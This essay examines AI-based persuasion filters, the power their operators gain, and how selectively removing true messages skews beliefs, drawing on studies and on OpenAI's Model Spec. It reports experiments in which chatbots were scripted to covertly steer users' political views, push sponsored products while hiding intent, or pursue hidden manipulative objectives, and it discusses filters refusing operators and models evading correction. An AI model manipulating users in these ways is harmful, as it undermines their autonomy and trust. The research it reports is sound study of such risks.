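# Persuasion Filters and the Power of Those Who Run Them

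## What a persuasion filter is and why people may want one

A persuasion filter is software that screens the messages reaching a person, on that person's behalf, and acts on those it classifies as fraudulent or manipulative. It may warn about these messages, label them, rank them lower, rewrite them or block them. The familiar spam filter looks for unwanted bulk mail and the fraud that comes with it. A full persuasion filter would also look for flattery meant to influence the user, false urgency, and sponsored recommendations presented as neutral advice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make this wider job feasible because they can check text against a written description of a tactic, even when the text matches no known example.

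A filter's operator is the firm, agency or group that sets its rules, runs it and can change it. The persuader is the person, organisation or AI system whose messages the filter screens. A filter is aligned if it faithfully follows its stated purpose and rules and has no hidden aims of its own. Even an aligned filter can give its operator a good deal of influence, because the operator chose those rules. Much of the worry about such tools, though, concerns filters that fail or that secretly serve someone other than the user.

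### One message, from arrival to correction

Suppose a charity emails an appeal for famine relief. It contains a photograph of a hungry child, a claim that each pound buys four meals, and a midnight deadline for a matched donation.

At intake, the filter obtains the text and any context the operator lets it use, such as the sender's address or the user's earlier correspondence with the charity. It then scores the message against a rule set, which consists of the written policy, lists, thresholds and training labels that decide what a filter acts on. The sender may appear on a blocklist, a list of senders, sites or items to refuse, which several services often share. Otherwise a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, estimates how likely the email is to be fraudulent or manipulative, and the filter acts if that estimate reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more manipulation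 but also produces more false positives, which are legitimate messages that the filter treats as fraudulent or manipulative. If the deadline is real and the sum about meals is right, a flag on the charity's email looks like a false positive, but it is a correct detection under a rule set that counts guilt-inducing photographs as manipulation.

A persuasion filter's rules can be short written definitions. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that monitors a person's conversation with a chatbot. After each exchange, the software sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate language model, along with short definitions of five "dark patterns", or designs that steer people against their own interests. The definition of sycophancy begins "Hollow flattery about the user". The definition of harmful generation covers encouragement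 to disregard health, safety, privacy or environmental risk, even in minor cases. In the trip-planning test, the chatbot was scripted to break this rule by encouraging high-calorie indulgence on holiday, which many people would consider a friendly remark. Because the model works directly from the definitions, an operator could change what the tool flags by rewriting one sentence, without retraining anything.

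The filter then acts. In AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks, names the suspected pattern and invites the user to reflect, without changing the chatbot's text. Afterward, the operator may keep a record of the message, the score and the action taken, though some operators keep very little. Google's scam detection for phone calls runs on the phone itself and stores no audio or transcript, according to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*. That protects the privacy of the people on the call, but it leaves no recording to check when a caller disputes a warning.

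In the last stage, feedback, the user moves an email out of the spam folder, dismisses an alert or reports something the filter missed, and the operator adjusts the rules. Feedback works poorly when the manipulation is subtle. The 150 participants who tested AI Watchdog could flag any message they thought was manipulative, and 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. An operator who relied only on user reports would therefore hear mostly about crude cases and irritating false alarms.

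### How much a filter takes out of the user's hands

The possible actions form a scale, from those that leave the whole decision with the user to those that leave none of it.

| Action | What reaches the user | Trace the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The whole message, with an interruption | The warning itself |
| Label | The whole message, with a verdict beside it | The label, though not always the reason for it |
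| Demote | The whole message, lower down or in another folder | A folder shows it; a reordered feed usually does not |
| Summarise or rewrite | The tool's version of the message | Only if the tool marks the change and links to the original |
| Block | Nothing | Only if the operator posts a notice or opens a log to the user |

A mild intervention by a filter can be harder to notice than a severe one. A browser that blocks a suspect page shows a full-screen fraud warning in its place and usually lets the user continue to the page. A social feed that moves a post far down the list removes nothing, but the user has no sign that anything happened.

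Scam-call detection is one of the gentler persuasion filters. The phone shows an alert when it recognises speech patterns common in fraud, and the user chooses whether to hang up, as Droid Life described in *Google adds one of the best Pixel calling features* (2026), when Google extended the feature from its Pixel phones to Samsung's Galaxy S26. The user has to switch it on, and it never runs on calls with the user's contacts, as Google explained in *Staying One Step Ahead*, but privacy advocates have still objected to the scanning of calls. For text messages Google chose the opposite default. PhoneArena reported at the launch, in *Google takes the battle to scammers with new tools for Android*, that scam detection for texts would be on unless the user turned off spam protection. Google justified the difference in *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* on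 the grounds that call audio is more ephemeral than messages, which phones store anyway. The argument is reasonable, but since most users leave defaults alone, Google was also deciding by itself how many people the filter would cover.

An ordinary spam filter demotes mail by moving it to a folder that few people check. Anyone can still open the folder and count the filter's mistakes, and researchers have measured Gmail's mistakes this way. AI assistants that triage mail go further. They sort an inbox by importance and offer a summary in place of the text, so a reader who trusts the summary never learns what the assistant left out.

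### Why a spam folder may no longer be enough

The case for something stronger rests on how persuasive AI systems have become. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) published their plans in advance and ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who each had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points, and in a later experiment they beat professional canvassers by 5.9. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to an AI system raised the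 average gift by about 21 pence over the control. Talking to canvassers who had worked for a firm with years of experience fundraising for that charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The source of the advantage matters for anyone designing a filter. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had actually made up (a correlation of 0.05). A filter that looked only for flattery or fear would therefore miss most of this persuasion. To catch it, a filter would have to check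 many facts quickly. Most of the effect did fade. Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

People had agreed to hold those conversations for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave 3,160 registered voters from three American states four weeks to get used to it, and then split them at random. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally over the next eight weeks. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

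| | Eight weeks, covert | One conversation, open |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the attitude scale (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point figure is too small to distinguish from zero, although the shift on the full attitude scale just reaches statistical significance. The effect was small partly because four in ten people in the covert group never met the message, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to prompt the subject. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest, so the brief asides also seem to have been weak. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a company less concerned about detection could push harder.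 Their study also tested adding arguments to a conversation, not removing messages from one.

Together, the two studies suggest that open, sustained argument with a fluent and well-informed machine is a larger danger than quiet bias in everyday chat. Shopping may be an exception. In the experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), at most 35.1% of participants in any group detected a chatbot steering them towards sponsored products, even though that group had been warned and saw prominent labels throughout. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 9.5% detected it. Most participants kept their choices even after learning of the steering. People who miss such steering even when it is labelled have some reason to want help noticing it.

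### Proposals for a fuller filter

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes suggested such help in *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay that draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She listed several possible defences, including machine-learning systems that can tell manipulative content from useful information at scale, which individuals would use to filter what they read and watch. She recommended that AI developers work on truthful systems, especially ones that let people filter content.

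Barnes's essay also contains much of the case against persuasion filters. She imagined an assistant so reliable in everyday matters that its owner lets it strongly filter incoming information, for instance through personalised news summaries, and becomes locked in to that product. She gave a 30% chance, a figure she called very made-up, that such assistants would become possible well before AI that can plan strategically over the long term. In her pessimistic scenario, persuasion becomes so powerful that people need protective filters "to stay sane", and ideological groups become almost completely isolated from one another.

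Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published more detailed designs in December 2025. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes "rhetoric highlighting", a layer over whatever a person is reading. The software would break a text into explicit and implied claims, fetch the passages that the text cites, and run classifiers for problems such as loaded language, selective quotation and misused statistics. It would then underline only the problems worth a reader's attention. Users could click through to the evidence or hide whole categories of flag. This counts as labelling on the scale of actions, and it leaves a full trace.

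Cost may determine who runs a persuasion filter. Forethought estimated that a person reads about 30 pages of 20 sentences each in an hour, and that analysing each sentence with five model calls of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) would take three million tokens. At the prices of the time, that would cost at least a dollar per hour of reading, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. The cost per reader is small when thousands of readers share the same analysis. Prices will probably fall, but as long as they matter, they favour one central set of judgements over a separate filter for each person.

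In January 2026 Forethought followed this with "guardian angels", in a second set of *Design Sketches* (2026). A guardian angel would monitor a person's mail, chat, documents and phone for decisions the person might regret. It would use much more data than a spam filter does, including recent keystrokes, calendar pressure, earlier commitments, and signs of tiredness or hurry, and would keep that data on the device where possible. Depending on the risk it detected, the software might do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. It could also be set to alert a trusted third party. This goes beyond a persuasion filter, since it screens the user's own conduct as well as other people's messages. "Fallen angels", which Forethought described as close relatives of these tools, would have much the same components but constrain or manipulate people's choices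 instead.

Early tests suggest that warnings protect people. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 participants seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw an interface that named each manipulative tactic, highlighted the words that used it and explained the motive behind it. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal. But every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so a tool that made people distrust any adviser would have scored just as well.

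In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions without the tool and 53.7% with a dismissible alert at the moment of detection. Neither briefing people beforehand nor forcing them to write a reply to each alert had a significant effect. The participants who resisted more did not flag more manipulation or report more awareness of it, so the alert changed what people did without measurably changing what they noticed. That makes the alert an influence in its own right, and whoever decides when it appears has some of that influence.

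### Persuasion, manipulation and the rule set

All of these designs assume that somebody can tell manipulation from fair persuasion. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons or evidence. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, defined the difference more exactly for AI output. In their account, both rational persuasion and manipulation are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

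El-Sayed and colleagues conceded that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. An appeal to emotion can still be rational persuasion, because they accept that good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account. The charity's photograph of a hungry child may be the most relevant fact in the email. The AI debaters are also hard to classify, since a stream of 37 claims is rational persuasion if the claims are true and manipulation if enough of them are false.

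Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. But what a classifier flags depends on the people who wrote its definitions or labelled its examples, and those people differ in their judgments. When two of AI Watchdog's designers independently judged 150 chatbot messages using a shared codebook, they disagreed about whether roughly one in eleven contained any manipulation. The manipulation in those conversations was scripted, and people would presumably disagree more about political speech or advertising.

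The operator has to settle such cases in advance for every user, which makes it a gatekeeper, the party that decides which messages reach an audience. A gatekeeper whom many people rely on has epistemic power, the ability to shape what other people know, notice or believe. It can have this power without abusing it. The rules may also change through capture, in which an outside or commercial interest gains control over decisions that were meant to serve users, or through mission creep, the gradual use of a filter for purposes beyond the one that justified it. An aligned filter doesn't protect against either, because it will follow the new rules just as it followed the old ones.

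So it matters a good deal who writes a filter's rules, who can read them and who can change them. In AI Watchdog, the researchers wrote the definitions and picked the model that applied them. The controls Google describes for scam detection let users turn the feature on or off, but not decide what counts as a scam. Forethought's readers could hide a category of flag they found useless, but someone else would still have chosen the categories.

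## How an operator gains power from a filter that works as intended

An operator's power over the people who use its filter depends on discretion and reach. Discretion is the freedom to choose and change what the filter does without anyone else's agreement. Reach is how many people rely on the same rules and how much of their reading those rules cover. Someone who writes a blocklist for their own inbox has complete discretion but affects only themselves. A large mail service that applied a public standard it could not change would have enormous reach but almost no discretion. An operator with a lot of both can shape what a large part of the public gets to read.

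An aligned filter has no aims beyond its rules, so its power belongs to whoever can rewrite them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) counts epistemic power among five kinds of power that AI redistributes, alongside economic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. It also treats some advanced AI systems as centres of power in themselves, a fourth actor beside people, states and enterprises, but that description suits an aligned filter poorly.

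### What the operator still decides

Suppose a newspaper reports that a bank has overcharged its customers. Even if the filter screening the report is aligned in every respect, whether the report gets through still depends on several choices by the operator.

The operator decides what counts as manipulation. If the definition covers "content designed to provoke anger at an institution", a well-sourced report on overcharging might qualify. The operator also sets the threshold for blocking a message, and small adjustments to it have large effects at scale. If an operator screens a billion legitimate messages a day and lets its false positive rate rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it blocks another million of them.

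An operator can use lists to override the classifier. Blocking the newspaper's web address stops its reports whatever they contain, while exempting the bank lets all its marketing through. The effect of training labels is harder to see. If the people who label examples tend to mark angry stories about banks as fearmongering, the classifier will learn to do the same, and the written policy won't show it. Changing the model can also change the verdicts, because two language models can apply the same written definition to the same report and disagree. An operator may switch models simply because the new one is cheaper.

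The operator can use updates to revise all of this after people have come to rely on the filter. Users have good reason to accept automatic updates, because fraudsters constantly change their methods and a fixed filter would soon be useless. But few users can tell an update that catches a new parcel-delivery scam from one that widens the definition of manipulation.

The operator also decides what to log. Without a record of blocked messages, the newspaper can no more contest a block than the caller can contest a scam warning. If the operator logs everything, it learns which appeals reached which people and how they responded, which would help anyone who wants to persuade them.

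### Rules written by the company that trains the model

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is a public example of rules written by an operator. It covers far more than filtering, but the same models can sort a person's mail or power another firm's filter. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a version organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them; developers, the firms that build products on those models, direct their applications within those boundaries; and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI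 rulebook around five core values* (2026) that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where OpenAI thinks people need protection.

The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier sets out the order of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user, such as by age. Below these are the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. Subject to the root rules, the document "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the lower levels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

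A start-up that built a persuasion filter on one of these models would be a developer in OpenAI's terms. The hierarchy would help it in one way. Text that the model only reads, such as a quoted email, carries no authority, so a persuader should not be able to get a message through by writing "approve this" in it. But OpenAI can insert system messages that outrank the start-up's instructions, and it says developers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. The start-up's customers would therefore depend on a second operator, OpenAI, which they did not choose.

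OpenAI has accepted some limits on its discretion. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it pointed to its commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also said it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not revenue. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that give way only to an explicit instruction, which makes departures from them easier to notice. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain it too, because it must make each change publicly.

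That last argument is fair but incomplete. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. OpenAI invites public comments and says they have led to many revisions, but outsiders do not vote. In the October revision, OpenAI demoted a rule about controlling side effects from root level to user level and removed a section headed "love humanity". Mowshowitz regretted both changes. He could object because OpenAI publishes each version, but he could not stop them. Publication also covers only part of what matters, since OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec omits some internal policy distinctions and describes the model, not the whole product around it.

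### Domination by a kindly operator

Even if an operator in this position behaves well for years, its users still have a complaint according to republican political philosophy, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit, who gave the modern statement of this view in *Republicanism* (1997), holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not it does so. Interference is arbitrary when the party interfering does not have to answer to the interests and opinions of the people affected. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because he lives as he likes only with the master's permission and has good reason to keep the master in a pleasant mood.

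Pettit did not object to all interference. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he described a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. A friend who refuses to give the key back that evening interferes with the drinker's choice but does not dominate the drinker, who set the terms. A persuasion filter is meant to work the same way. But if the operator can extend what the filter covers without asking the user, the user no longer sets the terms, and the operator dominates the user in Pettit's sense.

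The operator also gains power over senders, who never chose the filter. A newspaper that depends on the operator's goodwill has a reason to soften its reports, especially those about the operator, even if the operator has never blocked any of them.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference, replied to Pettit that power takes away little freedom if its holder is very unlikely to use it. On this view, a firm with a reputation to protect and no history of abuse is not much of a threat. The reply has some weight, but it judges what is likely from the firm's present managers and incentives, and both can change faster than people's reliance on the filter. A second objection is that users can leave. Frank Lovett argued in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) that domination depends partly on how dependent a person is on the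 relationship, which in turn reflects how hard it is to leave. A person who can replace a filter in a minute is in a very different position from a slave. The severity of the domination therefore depends a good deal on how easy the operator makes it to leave.

In 2025, two philosophers argued over personalised AI advisors, a product closely related to persuasion filters. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, proposed advisors that would help people decide according to their own values rather than a preloaded creed such as Stoicism or utilitarianism. The advisor would confront users with gaps between their stated values and their behaviour. Users would take part in both the deliberation and the decision, which Lang thought should protect them against "value hijacking".

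In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) answered from the "liberalism of fear", the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that preventing the worst evils comes before pursuing the greatest good. He feared that such advisors could be used to manipulate people "under conditions of unequal power". He argued that reasoning together does not make the user and the advisor equal, because the advisor can always reply that the user felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. He also worried that personalisation would turn injustices into matters of self-improvement. He proposed three constraints: non-domination should take priority, the public should be able to contest an advisor's operating norms, and some civic burdens should stay outside personalisation.

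Lang replied in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that a properly built advisor, once paired with a user, would have a "single intake valve" open only to what that user tells it. Outsiders could influence it only through its founding commitments, such as its logic, its standards of evidence and its theory of how values change, and developers could disclose those. As for the 132 occasions, he thought that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, as it would be if thirty friends and relatives said the same thing. He accepted that non-domination takes priority and supported public contestability, though he was unsure how much democratic control Queloz wanted. He opposed pushing civic beliefs on users, because an advisor that did so would no longer be personalised.

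On persuasion filters, Queloz has the stronger argument. A filter cannot have Lang's single valve, because its job is to take in what other people send. It also needs regular updates from its operator, and its founding commitments include a definition of manipulation, which people dispute far more than they dispute logic. Lang's guarantee holds only for companies that honour the design, and he conceded that checking that an advisor is not a "Trojan horse" for someone else's values is a separate and tricky matter.

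### Capture of the bodies that judge truth

An obvious response is to have a specialist body make the contested judgements instead of the operator. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worked through a version of this for AI systems' statements in *Truthful AI* (2021). They proposed that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would assess whether a system was reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements.

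Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship and propaganda. In their scenario, a group gets sympathetic judges, human or AI, appointed on a politicised subject, and the judges' first rulings are slanted. Later rulings rely on the early ones, either as precedent or because the body now uses AI systems that it previously certified as truthful. The slant can therefore last a long time, even if the group that arranged it has lost interest. They added that incompetence or increasingly rigid standards of truth could do similar damage without anyone planning it.

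Operators commonly train a new persuasion classifier on verdicts from the old one, so past verdicts serve as a form of precedent. Evans and colleagues also took some comfort that their standards would govern only what AI systems say, whereas a persuasion filter screens human speech from the first day. They called the possible spread of such controls to people "highly concerning".

Their suggested protections apply fairly well to persuasion filters. They wanted rulings to rest on outside evidence and stay open to revision, and AI systems to be free to state unpopular views with suitable caveats. They treated a ban on some opinions, even heavily caveated ones, as a warning sign. The nearest equivalent to allowing caveated views would be for a filter to label disputed messages instead of blocking them. They also thought that one group would find it harder to control several evaluating bodies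 than a single one, but admitted that having more bodies raises the chance that someone captures at least one. They were reasoning about institutions that did not yet exist, so their work shows how capture could happen but gives little evidence of how often it would.

### Could the filter refuse?

The filter might protect its users from its own operator. If it were loyal to them, it would refuse an order to hide the newspaper's report for the bank's benefit. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and according to Mowshowitz, under OpenAI's new Spec, its model should flag disagreements with decisions and signs of compromised oversight.

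But after a refusal the operator can retrain the model, swap it for a more obedient one, or blocklist the newspaper before the model reads anything. OpenAI wants its models to accept correction. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reported that the Model Spec's new section on human oversight tells the model not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. This is reasonable because models make mistakes, and no one could be held responsible for a filter that nobody could correct. OpenAI has also argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

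A refusal by the filter would still help, because it would force the operator to act deliberately and probably to involve engineers, who may object or talk to a journalist. It would work best against flagrant orders. If an operator added "undermining confidence in financial institutions" to its definition of manipulation, the filter would have no obvious reason to refuse, because false rumours about banks do harm and a rule against them sounds responsible.

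### Doing without a filter

People who go without a filter because they distrust its operator are still exposed to everyone else's influence. They hear from their bank's marketing department, from scammers, and increasingly from AI systems that argue better than champion debaters. Social media companies still choose, through their ranking systems, which posts these people see first. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes the choice of whether to use AI help as a dilemma. Complex decisions may overwhelm people who don't have that help and take away their agency, but people who use it may lose autonomy to whoever controls how the system presents their options.

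So the fair comparison is between a filter's operator and whoever would have the influence without the filter. Some filters will look good by this comparison. For example, a scam warning on a phone call takes power from criminals and gives the operator rather little.

The comparison has limits, though, because persuaders compete with one another and can usually add messages but not remove a rival's, while the operator of a blocking filter can remove anyone's. Ranking systems are a closer match, since a company can use them to bury posts as well as promote them, but a filter normally works on top of the ranking instead of replacing it. If the same company runs both, users who adopt the filter to escape manipulation give that company a second means of influence.

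### How one rule set comes to cover millions of people

The simplest way for a filter to reach many people is to be the default, as with Google's scam detection for texts. Firms pay heavily for default positions. In *United States v. Google* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and devices. Users could change the setting at any time, but Google evidently expected that most would not.

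User reports give large operators an advantage. Each report of a scam or a wrongly blocked message gives the operator another training example, so the filter with the most users tends to improve fastest, and its quality attracts more users. People benefit from the better filter, which is why sensible people may all choose the same product. But training on reports also applies some users' judgements to the rest. If thousands of subscribers mark a campaign group's newsletter as spam because they are tired of it, the filter may start hiding it from people who still want to read it.

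Operators can also extend their reach by sharing lists, even when their products look separate. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek used "content cartels" to describe arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. Her leading example was a database of terrorist images and videos that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced in 2016. When one company identifies such an image or video, it adds a hash, a short code computed from the file, which the other members can use to find copies on their own services. Each member decides what to do about a match, but a company with few moderators has good reason to trust the database. Outsiders can't check the entries for mistakes.

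Douek accepted that such cooperation helps small platforms that could never build their own detection systems. A shared list of manipulative senders would help in the same way, because a new filter company could start with a good list on its first day. But whoever maintained the list would have discretionary power over the users of every product that relied on it, most of whom would never have heard of the maintainer.

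The fourth route is bundling the filter with a personal agent, an AI system that reads mail, browses the web and buys things for its user. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models already curate much of the information people receive, and they expect future agents to gain more access to email, calendars and personal documents. Such an agent has to decide which messages deserve its user's attention, so it acts as a filter even if nobody calls it one. People will choose it because it books their travel or remembers their preferences. Anyone who then dislikes its filtering may have to give up those other services as well, and this kind of dependence is central to Lovett's account of domination.

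These agents are spreading quickly from a small base. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). That is roughly 3 in every 100 residents of the two countries. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, for its more expensive plans in September and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026). The number of accounts does not measure how many people let an agent sort their messages, but it does suggest that a filter bundled with a popular agent could gain millions of users before many of them had thought about its rules.

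### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

Suppose each operator has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a given legitimate report, such as the one about the bank. In one country, a single operator screens everyone's messages. In another, five operators each screen the messages of a fifth of the population, and their mistakes are independent, so one operator's error doesn't make another's more likely.

| | One operator | Five independent operators |
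|---|---|---|
| Expected share of people who miss the report | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that nobody misses it | 95% | 77% |
| Chance that some people miss it and others receive it | 0% | 23% |
| Chance that everyone misses it | 5% | About 3 in 10 million |

The expected share is the same because each person faces a 5% chance of losing the report in either country. The last row differs so much because all five operators must make the same mistake to hide a report from everyone, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or 0.0000003125. If newspapers published 100,000 such reports, the single operator would hide about 5,000 of them from the whole country, whereas with five operators all of them would almost certainly reach at least some people.

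The country with five operators has a 23% chance that at least one group misses the report, against 5% in the other country. But when only one group misses it, other people still have it and can pass it on, and a reader who hears about it from a colleague can ask why it never arrived. If nobody receives the report, no reader has a reason to ask. The error is therefore much more likely to be discovered in the country with five operators, whatever effect missing reports have on what people go on to believe.

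The same numbers apply to capture. If an outside interest has a 5% chance of capturing any given operator, it has a 23% chance of capturing at least one of five operators and almost no chance of capturing all five. Evans and colleagues described this trade-off for bodies that judge truth.

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one decision system algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms that hire from the same pool of candidates and rank them with either their own evaluators or a shared algorithm. Even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's evaluators, and each firm does well to adopt it, the firms together can end up with worse hires than if they had all used their own evaluators. This is because firms that share the algorithm all underrate the same good candidates, whom independent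 evaluators sometimes spot.

As in the hiring model, individual and collective interests can conflict when people choose filters. Each person may be right to pick the most accurate filter, and everyone may still be worse off because they all picked the same one. The particular loss in the hiring model does not carry over, because firms compete for candidates, whereas two people can read the same report.

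*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the welfare lost in a hiring market where firms act on advice, and concludes that monoculture in such markets does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves other models of monoculture as an open question. For filters, though, a measure of total welfare could miss the main danger. The expected share of people who lose the report is the same in both countries, so adding up each person's loss would rate the countries equal.

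The advantage of having five operators depends heavily on their independence. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Rival filters would do so only to the extent that they made different mistakes, and they may well make the same ones. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports experiments in which training models on the same data reliably increased how often the same person got a bad result from all of them.

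Even a little sharing between operators makes it much more likely that everyone misses the same report. Suppose the five operators judge nine reports in ten independently, but for the tenth they all follow one shared list, which also errs 5% of the time. The chance that everyone misses a given report is then about 10% of 5%, or 1 in 200. That is about 16,000 times the chance if the operators judged every report independently, even though people can still choose among five brands of filter.

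## How removing true messages changes what people believe

If customers judge a bank by the balance of what they read about it, those who never receive the newspaper's report on overcharging will come to think better of the bank, although nobody has told them anything false. How far their beliefs move depends on which messages the filter removes and how much the customers know about the removal.

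### Ten truthful reports

Suppose a new policy is either harmful or harmless, and a reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. Newspapers publish truthful reports on it, but each report covers a single town, so a harmful policy sometimes looks fine and a harmless one sometimes looks bad. A report is critical with probability 0.6 if the policy is harmful and 0.4 if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, each critical report multiplies the odds that the policy is harmful by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each favourable report divides them by 1.5.

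Ten reports arrive, six critical and four favourable. The favourable ones cancel four of the critical ones, and the other two raise the odds to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. A reader of all ten therefore puts the chance that the policy is harmful at 69%.

Now add a filter that removes each critical report with a 50% chance, and suppose it removes three of these six. A reader who doesn't know about the removal sees three critical reports and four favourable ones, and estimates a 40% chance that the policy is harmful. The reader now thinks the policy is probably harmless, despite having read only true reports and reasoned from them correctly.

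A reader who knows the removal rule, but not how many reports the filter removed, can correct for most of the filter's effect. If the policy is harmful, 30 critical and 40 favourable reports out of every 100 get through, so 3 in 7 visible reports are critical. If it is harmless, 20 critical and 60 favourable reports get through, so 1 in 4 is critical. A visible critical report is thus stronger evidence than it looks, multiplying the odds of harm by 12/7, while a favourable one is weaker, multiplying them by 16/21. Three critical and four favourable reports give odds of about 1.7 to 1, or a 63% probability of harm, assuming the reader infers nothing from the total of seven visible reports. A reader who also learns that the filter removed three reports can add them back and return to 69%.

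With more reports, the readers' beliefs move much further apart. In the last column of this table, newspapers have published 100 reports, 60 of them critical, and the filter has removed 30.

| Reader | Belief in "harmful" after 10 reports | After 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| Doesn't know about the filter | 40% | 1.7% |
| Knows the removal rule only | 63% | 99.5% |
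| Knows the rule and the number removed | 69% | Over 99.9% |

If the filter removes more than a third of the critical reports, favourable reports outnumber critical ones even when the policy is harmful. The more an unaware reader then reads, the more confident they become of the wrong answer. If the filter removes less than a third, an unaware reader still tends towards the truth, but more slowly.

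An operator could produce this result without any opinion about the policy. Critical reports are more likely to quote angry people and show photographs of victims, so a rule against content designed to provoke anger would catch more of them. The damage comes from the difference between the removal rates for critical and favourable reports. If the filter had removed half of all ten reports regardless of their content, it would typically have left three critical and two favourable, and the reader would have reached 60%, less certain than 69% but on the same side. If both filters removed the same number of reports, their overall false positive rates would not show this difference.

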